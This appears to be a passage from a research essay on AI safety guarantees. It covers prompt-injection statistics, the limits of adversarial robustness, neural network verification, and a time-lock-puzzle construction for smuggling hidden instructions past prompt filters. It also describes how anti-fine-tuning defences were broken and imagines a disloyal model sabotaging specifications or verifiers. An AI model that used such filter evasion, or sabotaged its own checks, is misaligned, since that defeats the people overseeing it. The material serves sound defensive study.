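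By May 2026 the plan had changed. Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser. Ammann writes that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to tools that help AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs, and it now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems, though existing projects will run to completion.

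ARIA says it changed its plan mainly because events disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't control a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs at home, but verified software can still protect the computers the attacker wants to break into. The change is reasonable, but it moves the programme away from proving that an AI system's own actions are safe and towards making its targets harder to attack.

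The new plan has no results to judge yet. In a funding call that closed in July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. It now accepts applications at any time, reviews them quarterly, and expects to fund only a few. The programme ends in late 2027.

AI has become much better at proving theorems, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. They reported that AI systems proved 56.5% of a set of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. By 2026 AI was helping with new research. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* includes proofs in an appendix that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote and the researchers checked and refined, though the researchers found the main results themselves.

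This weakens the objection that proofs take too much work. Ammann notes that the effort of verifying software has historically risen steeply with its size, and she expects AI to change that. If it does, a kernel like seL4 might no longer take 20 person-years to verify. But that wouldn't make it easier to decide what to prove. Ammann writes that as proving becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to review those very carefully.

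Checking the specification includes checking for sabotage if AI helps to write it. A disloyal model could propose a rule that the assistant must never output the payroll password, then supply a valid proof that the assistant follows the rule. The proof checker would accept the proof, but the assistant could still send the password spelled backwards.

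## The case that the comparison with cryptography fails

Sceptics accept that signatures and proofs work, but they object to the word "guarantee" for any claim about what a trained network will do. A cryptographer can estimate how much computing it would take to forge a signature, and how much more a longer key would require. Nobody can make such an estimate for getting a network to misbehave, and sceptics attribute this more to how networks are made than to a lack of effort.

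### Carlini's three numbers

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at Google, put the objection on a slide. He had spent years breaking defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network err, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The slide appears in Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, which credits the idea to David Evans of the University of Virginia. It compares how often attacks succeed in three fields:

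| Field | Normal success rate | Experts call it broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Computer systems | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ |

The chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try is 1 in 2^128. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if an attack does just twice as well as guessing, even if the attack would still take longer than the lifetime of the universe. They do so because attacks only improve. In machine learning, people considered a defence respectable if it stopped half of all attacks, and called it broken when it stopped none.

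In *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini explains why researchers and attackers see the same result differently. The best image classifiers correctly classified 50% to 70% of the altered images. A researcher would call 70% remarkable because the starting point was zero. To an attacker, it means trying about four times, because the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$.

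Carlini concludes in his slides that machine learning is "crypto pre-Shannon". Claude Shannon gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s and proved that one cipher met it. Before that, people designed ciphers that looked hard to break and waited to see whether anyone broke them. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, credits the phrase to Carlini and asks whether researchers can ever describe attackers of neural networks as precisely as cryptographers describe attackers of ciphers.

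In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (2021), Carlini repeated the comparison with cryptography and reported a test of 13 defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. He and his colleagues broke all 13, mostly by reusing known attacks, and cut accuracy to roughly zero.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Those numbers are old, and they describe image classifiers. The closest equivalent for language models is prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in an email for the assistant that summarises it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition to find such attacks, with staff from rival AI companies and from US and UK government institutes. The security company Gray Swan, which led the work, used the competition to build a benchmark with 1,130 attacks that had worked against many models.

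| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks that succeed | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | $2^{-9.0}$ |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | 1 | 0.21% | $2^{-8.9}$ |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% | $2^{-5.6}$ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% | $2^{-2.3}$ |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan's public tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% | $2^{-5.4}$ |
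| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan's public tracker | Up to 15 | 94.3% | $2^{-0.1}$ |

The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Opus 5. The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last two rows come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tests differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

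The success rate of attacks on the best models is now clearly below $2^{-1}$. But a rate of 0.2% is still about 2,000 times higher than $2^{-20}$, the rate at which an ordinary computer system would count as broken according to Carlini's slide. Some widely available models hardly resist attacks better than the image classifiers of 2019 did.

An average success rate can also understate the risk, because a real attacker who found the weakest scenario would have no reason to try the others. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on controlling a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All of the successes, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, came in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time.

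The most encouraging result is for web browsing. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, all ten attack attempts failed in each of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title, but also mentions that OpenAI had admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even if the 1,290 attempts were independent, the absence of any successes would only show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.23%. Showing by testing alone that it is below $2^{-32}$, at the same confidence, would take around 13 billion attempts, all of them failures. Anthropic itself warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because attackers invent new ones.

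### Partial credit for the attacker

Cryptographers choose the parts of a signature scheme so that they can prove it secure, but nobody chooses a neural network's weights to make an attack difficult. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, then accept the weights that training produces.

With the standard cipher AES, a guess that gets 127 of the 128 key bits right produces output that looks as random as the output of any other wrong guess, so an attacker cannot tell when a guess is close. The cipher's designers achieved this by mixing the data many times over.

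A network has to give partial credit, because training depends on finding which small changes to the weights lower the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation on the input. Imagine a detector that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. If we change every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the total moves by about 0.01. If we choose each direction to match the sign of the pixel's weight, the total moves by

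$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

The picture changes by equally little in both cases, but the second change has a hundred times the effect.

Many defences tried to hide this information from attackers. Carlini described one, called distillation, to The Cognitive Revolution. It used a teacher network to train a student network, whose outputs became so extreme that the computer rounded the attacker's signal to zero. The inventors thought the teacher was making the student more robust, but attackers could recover the signal by calculating with more decimal places.

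According to Carlini, typing persuasive messages to a language model often works better than mathematical attacks, which ought to be stronger because they use more information, and he doesn't know why. Cryptographers, by contrast, can list the known attacks on AES and prove that some of them, such as differential attacks, will never beat trying every key.

### No equivalent of a longer key

Cryptographic schemes have a security parameter, usually the length of the key. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key raises the number of possible keys from $2^{128}$ to $2^{256}$, while the defender's work in AES grows only from 10 rounds of mixing to 14. Carlini estimates that a determined person could carry out $2^{60}$ steps on their own machine and that a country might manage $2^{80}$. A defender who worries about countries can pick a longer key.

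Nobody has found a setting that does this for a network. One candidate is the amount of training against attacks. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and reports that the share of hidden instructions its models resist rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about 18-fold. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a case in which training on more injection attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same attack thousands of times.

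Even on the generous assumption that every doubling of this training halves the attacker's success rate, going from $2^{-9}$ to $2^{-32}$ would take 23 doublings, or about eight million times as much training. Reaching $2^{-128}$ would take 119 doublings, whereas a cryptographic key gets the same improvement from 119 extra bits.

Stacking detectors is a better candidate. If each detector missed one attack in ten, and they failed independently, ten of them would miss only one in ten billion. Each new detector would take the defender the same effort and cut the attacker's chances tenfold. Carlini compares this to the repeated mixing inside a cipher, and says most secure systems in practice rely on layers of defence.

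Detectors can't be assumed to fail independently, because an attacker can look for one input that fools them all. In the Anthropic tests, adding detectors that scan incoming data cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding tasks from 0.56% to 0.18%. But with another model, Mythos 5, the attacker broke 8 of 40 scenarios without the detectors and 11 with them. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Carlini, describes an experiment in which detectors inside a network watched for a certain kind of database code. Attackers easily fooled a single detector. They could also fool detectors on every layer, but the resulting code was so bad that it would have been of little use. So layers can make attacks harder, but nobody has a formula for how much harder.

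### What counts as a break

In the signature game, the referee can always tell who won. For neural networks, people disagree about what an attack is. Research on images usually limits the attacker to small changes and measures the size of a change by its norm, as Shang and colleagues do for changes to weights. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 gives a norm of

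$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.05^2} = 5$$

Turning 25 white pixels black also gives a distance of $\sqrt{25 \times 1^2} = 5$. Most people would barely notice the first change, but the second could turn an 8 into a 3, in which case the network would be right to change its answer. Distance measures are Carlini's second reason for using the term "pre-Shannon", and he illustrates the problem with altered images that have the same norm.

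Evans considers a definition that avoids the problem, under which an attack succeeds if the network's answer differs from the true label. A perfect classifier would then be completely safe. But if we had a program that could work out the true label, we wouldn't need the network. Advocates of proof have the same difficulty defining harm or loyalty, and it arises even in a task as simple as deciding whether a picture shows a 3.

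### A signed prompt is still only text

An attacker can send hostile instructions to a model even if it has no backdoor, its weights carry a valid signature, and the server provably runs it correctly.

Databases once had a similar weakness. People typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command first, with blanks in it, and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. A model reads its developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but how the model responds to them is learned, like the rest of its behavior.

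A company could sign its own instructions, and the server could check the signature before passing them to the model. That would prove who sent them. But an email assistant also has to read unsigned messages from strangers. The server could label those messages as untrusted, but the label is another input, and its effect depends on the model's weights. Signing every email wouldn't be enough either, because an honest colleague may forward a message that contains an attack.

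Training helps. OpenAI reports 99.99% success on tests where users try to override developer or system instructions. That is still one failure in 10,000, and the tests cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Zico Kolter, chief scientist at Gray Swan, warns in the iAfrica report that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

Bruce Schneier argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that stopping every prompt injection is impossible, though developers have become much better at stopping particular kinds. This view is roughly right. One of his readers replied that nobody has proved it impossible to stop them all, and that a model with a different architecture might keep instructions and data apart. That is a fair objection to the word "impossible", but it is not a reason to trust the models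 that companies sell today.

### A puzzle that the filter has no time to solve

Companies also put filters in front of their models to reject dangerous prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on what such filters can do.

The model in the theorem is untrusted. The people who build the filter may query the model as often as they like, but the filter can't use the model's weights and has to run much faster than the model. Otherwise the filter would need as much computation as the model, and somebody would have to check the filter too. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through. The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter of this kind can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent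 ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one person can create quickly but that anyone else needs a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The classic example multiplies two secret primes to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The obvious method is to square $r$, take the remainder after division by $n$, and repeat this $t$ times. Someone who knows the prime factors of $n$ has a shortcut. Take $n = 3 \times 11 = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. With the primes, we can reduce the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ modulo $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, which leaves 4, and then calculate $2^4 = 16$. If $t$ is a billion and $n$ has 2,048 bits, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion.

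The attacker uses the puzzle to hide an instruction:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle, finds the solution with the shortcut, and uses it as the key to encrypt the harmful instruction. With some extra work, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits.
2. The attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts. It needs random bits to choose its words, for example 0 for "Hi" and 1 for "Hello". The attacker gives it the puzzle and the encrypted instruction to use as its random bits.
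3. The model works out the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

The second step is harder than the example suggests, because word choices are rarely an even split. If a word has a probability of one in four, the bits 00 might select it, while 01, 10 and 11 all select the alternative. Someone who sees the alternative can't tell which of the three pairs selected it. Ball and colleagues carry this uncertainty into the next choice, so the model can eventually recover all the bits.

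The filter receives an ordinary, polite prompt. To tell it from an innocent one, the filter would have to distinguish the hidden bits from random ones, which is impossible in the time available under the assumption. Here the cryptographic guarantee protects the attacker's message from the defender. Some newer time-lock puzzles are based on a version of Learning With Errors, the kind of problem that the ML-DSA signature standard also relies on.

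Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions for cases in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can find the hidden prompts, even if it runs longer than the model. That is close to a backdoor that nobody can detect from outside. They also prove that a model can be built whose harmful answers look just like harmless ones to any efficient filter that reads them. But in this theorem an imaginary judge decides what is harmful by solving a puzzle hidden in the text, which is very different from checking an answer for a stolen password.

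A filter could also paraphrase every prompt, which might scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues show that this defence fails if a watermark, a hidden mark in a text, can survive the same edits. They also say that fully provable watermarks are beyond current methods, so the defence has not been completely ruled out.

They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. This goes further than the theorem, which proves only that some models defeat every fast filter, not that any particular model does. They admit that their model may be contrived. It has to look for puzzles in its prompts and solve them, which no developer would train it to do by accident. They reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, citing a programming flaw in Ethereum contracts that people considered theoretical until somebody used it in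 2016 to steal over $60 million.

The theorem doesn't apply to a defender who can look inside the model. Anyone monitoring the model's computation would easily notice if it squared huge numbers a billion times before answering a simple question. The theorem also doesn't apply to limits on what the model can do. A hidden instruction to empty a bank account does no harm if the model has no access to the account.

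### Retraining released weights

Developers who publish a model's weights lose control over later training, even if they sign the original. Some researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights, so that the model remains useful but resists training for harmful purposes.

In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini describes two such attempts, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise tries to make the network's internal signals too noisy for harmful training to work. TAR trains the network against simulated attempts to retrain it. Students he advised defeated both with fairly ordinary changes to the training procedure. As soon as he read the TAR paper, he expected the defence to fail because it was trained only against weak, one-step attacks. Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers years earlier, and stronger attacks broke those defences too.

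Carlini's account ends in early 2025, and two failures don't prove that nobody can do better. But there is a general reason to doubt that anyone can, because people with the weights can calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want, and useful fine-tuning depends on the same calculation. Carlini compares the task to making a hammer that can build houses but can't be used for seven particular bad purposes.

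Cryptographers have a tool that could help in principle, indistinguishability obfuscation. In Carlini's description, it would let someone run a program on their own computer without learning anything more than they could by sending it questions. An attacker couldn't usefully edit weights protected this way. But he says the technique is nowhere near ready for neural networks, and people could still trick the protected model with hostile prompts. For now, developers can either keep the weights secret or accept that others can change them. Carlini's main worry about policy is that a government might require developers to use a defence that doesn't work.

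### Building around a model that makes mistakes

Carlini's median prediction was that models would stay roughly as easy to attack as in early 2025. The 2026 results for the best models look better than that, but his practical advice doesn't depend on the prediction. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people should build systems that can survive a model's mistakes, much as companies do with employees. A programmer who wants to change a company's software usually needs a colleague to approve it, which catches both honest errors and sabotage.

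His example is an AI agent that browses the web. Web pages mark password boxes in their code, so the ordinary software that carries out the agent's actions can refuse to type into them and ask the user to do it instead. Nothing an attacker writes can change this rule, because it isn't part of the model, and it would hold even if somebody had replaced the weights. Microsoft has extended the idea in FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as blocking hidden instructions deterministically by controlling the flow of information. Software of this kind tracks which data came from untrusted sources and restricts what that data can influence.

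These limits make the agent less useful. The rule in Carlini's example fails on some websites because their custom password boxes lack the standard mark. A stricter rule would block typing on any unfamiliar page, but then the agent couldn't fill in forms there. A company could also forbid its email assistant to write to anyone outside the company once the assistant has read a stranger's message. This would stop many thefts, but the assistant could no longer answer customers.

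The company could instead have a person approve risky actions, but people stop paying attention if they get too many requests. Labenz mentions that his security camera mistakes squirrels for people so often that he now ignores all its alerts. People may also start to ignore an assistant that asks for approval 50 times a day.

Even so, this is the most useful part of the sceptics' case, because it moves the security problem to software that people know how to check. The rules could run on a verified system like seL4, and signatures could protect them from tampering. Schneier warns in an older essay, *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, that he expects most attacks on AI systems to target the ordinary software around the model. Researchers had built a plastic turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun, but a hacker could get a similar result by breaking into the computer and swapping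 the labels for "turtle" and "gun".

### Cryptography before it had a theory

The natural reply to "pre-Shannon" is that cryptography was once pre-Shannon too. Schneier's essay calls machine learning a "sloppy misunderstood mess", far less mathematically sound than cryptography. But it also says that in the 1990s researchers regularly broke new ciphers soon after publication, and that the field settled down once people understood attack and defence better. Evans uses the older example of the alchemists, who had a clear goal, an established theory and careful laboratory methods. They never turned lead into gold, but their work led to modern chemistry.

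The history of AES supports this reply. Carlini points out that AES, unlike some public-key schemes, has no proof that reduces its security to one simple assumption. AES came out of decades in which cryptographers broke ciphers and fixed the weaknesses they found. They can prove that it resists certain kinds of attack, but they trust it more generally because very good people have tried and failed to break it. Perhaps networks could become trustworthy in the same way. In Anthropic's browsing test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5.

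Carlini thinks neural networks will be harder to secure than ciphers. A cipher only has to resist attack, so its designers can keep it simple and add more mixing whenever they are worried. A language model has to be useful first, and developers can't make it reject every unusual input. Ciphers also stay the same for decades while people study them, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, so even years of failed attacks on one model would be little evidence that the next is secure.

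The sceptics are right that no model in 2026 has a guarantee comparable to that of a signature scheme. But the historical comparison doesn't show that such a guarantee is impossible, and even Carlini listed two kinds of defence that had survived his attacks. They were adversarial training, which stops some attacks but comes without a proof, and certified defences, which are proven to work only against small changes to an input.

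## How much can be proved about a trained network

Even a perfect specification is of little use if nobody can prove that a network of realistic size meets it. Testing is much easier, but it only puts an upper bound on the average failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of random inputs, its chance of passing a million random tests is $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$. This is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, when $p$ is 3 in a million, so passing all million tests gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in a million.

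A backdoor whose trigger contains 128 secret bits would easily pass a test on random inputs, because a random input sets it off about once in $2^{128}$ tries. At a billion tries a second, that many would take around $10^{22}$ years.

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. It looks for either a proof that the property holds for every input in the set or a counterexample, which is an input for which the property fails.

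### Splitting a network into cases

Most research on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. If we know the sign of $z$, the neuron is a linear function and easy to analyse. The difficulty comes from neurons whose input could have either sign.

Take the tiny network

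$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

and suppose we want to know how large $y$ can get. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest value of each neuron separately. Both ReLUs can produce anything from 0 to 1, so the method concludes that $y$ is at most 2. That is true but too pessimistic, because the two neurons can't both reach 1 for the same $x$.

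Splitting on the sign of $x$ gives the right answer. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero and $y = x$. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first is zero and $y = -x$. The maximum is 1 in both cases.

Better bounds can avoid the split. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Using this line for both neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

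because the $x$ terms cancel. Interval bounds lose this information, while linear bounds carry it from layer to layer. For a lower bound, any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Equal slopes for our two neurons give the true minimum of 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only −1, so it pays to search for good slopes.

In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and verifiers have to split the problem into cases. With $n$ undecided neurons there are up to $2^n$ cases. Twenty neurons give about a million, and 300 give more than $10^{90}$. Branch and bound is designed to avoid checking most of them. It computes a bound for the whole input set, splits only if the bound isn't good enough, and drops any case as soon as its bound proves the property.

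Katz, Barrett and colleagues took a related approach in *Reluplex* (2017). Their program treats a network as a system of linear equations and temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. It then fixes the mismatches one by one and, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), often doesn't need to split a neuron. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and it handled networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

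### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But a method that could always quickly find a counterexample, or show that none exists, would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them in decades of trying.

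One of these problems is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With true written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The combination $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ is zero when $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it can rule out fractional values. A network with one neuron for each condition and two for each variable therefore turns the problem into the question of whether the network can produce a certain output.

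The result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 100 networks built from puzzles like this, with up to 100 variables each. The best tools solved every one. Networks from ordinary training may also be easier than the worst case, although an attacker could build a hard one on purpose.

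Transformers are harder still. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether any input makes a transformer give a certain output. This is the question an inspector would ask about a backdoor. They study encoders, which read a text and classify it, under several assumptions:

| Assumption | Can a program always find the answer? |
|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, idealised arithmetic | No: the problem is undecidable |
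| Inputs of any length, precision that grows slowly with length | No: still undecidable |
| Inputs up to a fixed length | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete, or worse if the limit is a huge number written in a few digits |
| Inputs of any length, numbers with a fixed number of bits | Yes, but the time needed can grow exponentially |

Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer for every such transformer, however long it runs. This matters less for real language models, because they run on hardware with a fixed number of bits and accept prompts of limited length, so in principle somebody could try every prompt. In practice there are far too many to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

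The last row is worse because its problems are NEXPTIME-hard. Computer scientists have proved that such problems have no fast general solution, whereas they only believe this about NP-complete problems. Sälzer and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic method that always gives the right answer is impractical for the models in that row. They don't rule out methods that sometimes return "don't know", and nearly every practical tool for transformers works this way.

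### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The verification competition best shows what current tools can do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers, allowing a few minutes or less for most questions. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, about 94%.

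The table shows its results on eight of the benchmarks. "Disproved" means that it found a counterexample.

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
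| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much the field has improved. They have 300 neurons each, so a naive search could face $2^{300}$ cases. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds.

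The control systems come closest to what supporters of behaviour proofs want, because the proofs cover every state the system can be in. An attacker would have no unusual input left to exploit. But these networks take only two to six numbers as input. An image classifier takes thousands, so researchers usually try to prove something much narrower, that the answer stays the same if somebody changes each pixel of one particular picture by a tiny amount.

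Size alone is therefore a poor guide to what can be proved. The 18 claims about VGG16 covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. If only one pixel can change, most neurons deep in the network may never switch sign, which leaves few cases to check separately. The vision transformers are toy models with two or three layers and less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG16, but attention uses more complicated functions than ReLU, and their benchmark's organisers had left out the questions that simple methods could answer.

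### A wider network that nobody can check

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which most people wouldn't notice.

| Network | Correct on normal pictures | Correct and proven to resist every allowed change | Verifier ran out of time |
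|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network is more accurate, but fewer of its results were proved. The verifier ran out of time on it twice as often as on the standard network, even with 1,000 seconds per picture. If all those unfinished cases were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and beat the standard one. A developer who wanted proofs might therefore choose the standard network even though the wide one could be safer.

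Allowing each pixel to change by 8 steps instead of 2 reduces the standard network's proven accuracy to 35.49%. A backdoor trigger can make much larger changes. A black sticker on a white sign changes some pixels by the full 255 steps, so a proof about tiny changes doesn't cover it.

A proof for the sentence filters has a different gap. These filters check, for example, whether a user is asking if they're talking to a machine. A language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, which a small classifier takes as input. The verifier checks only the classifier, for a box of inputs that contains the numbers for many paraphrases of one sentence. An attacker who put a backdoor in the language model could make a triggered sentence produce numbers outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

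### Who verifies the verifier?

The verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one answer that was wrong or whose counterexample they couldn't confirm. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and an unfinished tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug.

Organisers can catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the questions with known counterexamples, so a program that always printed "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT may still be better than α,β-CROWN on this benchmark, but it received ten penalties on others.

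Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid this problem by having the tool produce a formal proof that a small, trusted program can check. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, users have to trust many thousands of lines of code and whoever wrote them. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was developed over two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and received no penalties. That supports the prediction that AI will make verification less laborious. Using AI to write verifiers also makes independent checking more important, because a disloyal model could write one that fails to detect the model's own backdoor.

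Rounding causes another difficulty because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A network that provably gives the right answer in exact arithmetic may give the wrong one on a real machine if its scores for two answers are almost equal. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues specified one version of the software used to check counterexamples, but they acknowledge that this only makes borderline results repeatable.

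### Language models, one layer or one prompt at a time

Nobody in the competition entered a large language model. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main methods of formal verification still work only for small networks. Researchers therefore prove properties of parts of a language model, or of its behaviour on a single prompt.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simplified networks that researchers use to explain what happens inside a language model. They want to prove that the simplified version stays close to the original when somebody replaces words with synonyms. Existing verifiers can't follow the synonyms through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff take one layer at a time and collect the internal values that reach it. The proof covers a region around these values, but it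 doesn't show that every hostile prompt produces values inside that region.

In the same study, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of sentences when a single word was replaced with a synonym. Of the 1,080 claims about the sentence filters, 662 were also false. A verifier can't prove a false claim, so researchers have to train a robust language model before anyone can prove that it is robust.

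*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also studies GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. For very small changes to the model's internal numbers, its method certified 47.9% of the attention queries it examined in the second layer, compared with 0.2% for an older method. These figures cover only one of GPT-2's 12 layers.

*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's whole reply to one prompt will obey a rule, such as not containing a password. The bounds start at 0 and 1. Its program then explores possible replies and adds up their probabilities. If it finds acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.6 and leaks with a total of 0.1, the true probability of an acceptable reply must be between 0.6 and 0.9. The bounds are correct whenever the program stops, and they tighten the longer it runs.

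A related method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a lower limit on the chance of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. A lower limit can show that the model is dangerous on that prompt, but not that it is safe. Bounds for a single prompt are useful for checking a known risk, but they don't help against a hidden trigger because the inspector doesn't know which prompt to test.

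### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker certificate, but it works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning answer has probability $p$ on the noisy copies, no change to the picture smaller than

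$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the curve to its left. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this point is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

To see why, imagine an attacker who changes the picture by a distance $r$. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The worst possible network would give one answer on one side of a flat boundary and a different answer on the other side, with the attacker moving straight towards it. For this network, the chance of the original answer falls from $p$ to

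$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which reaches one half exactly when $r = R$. Every other network does at least as well.

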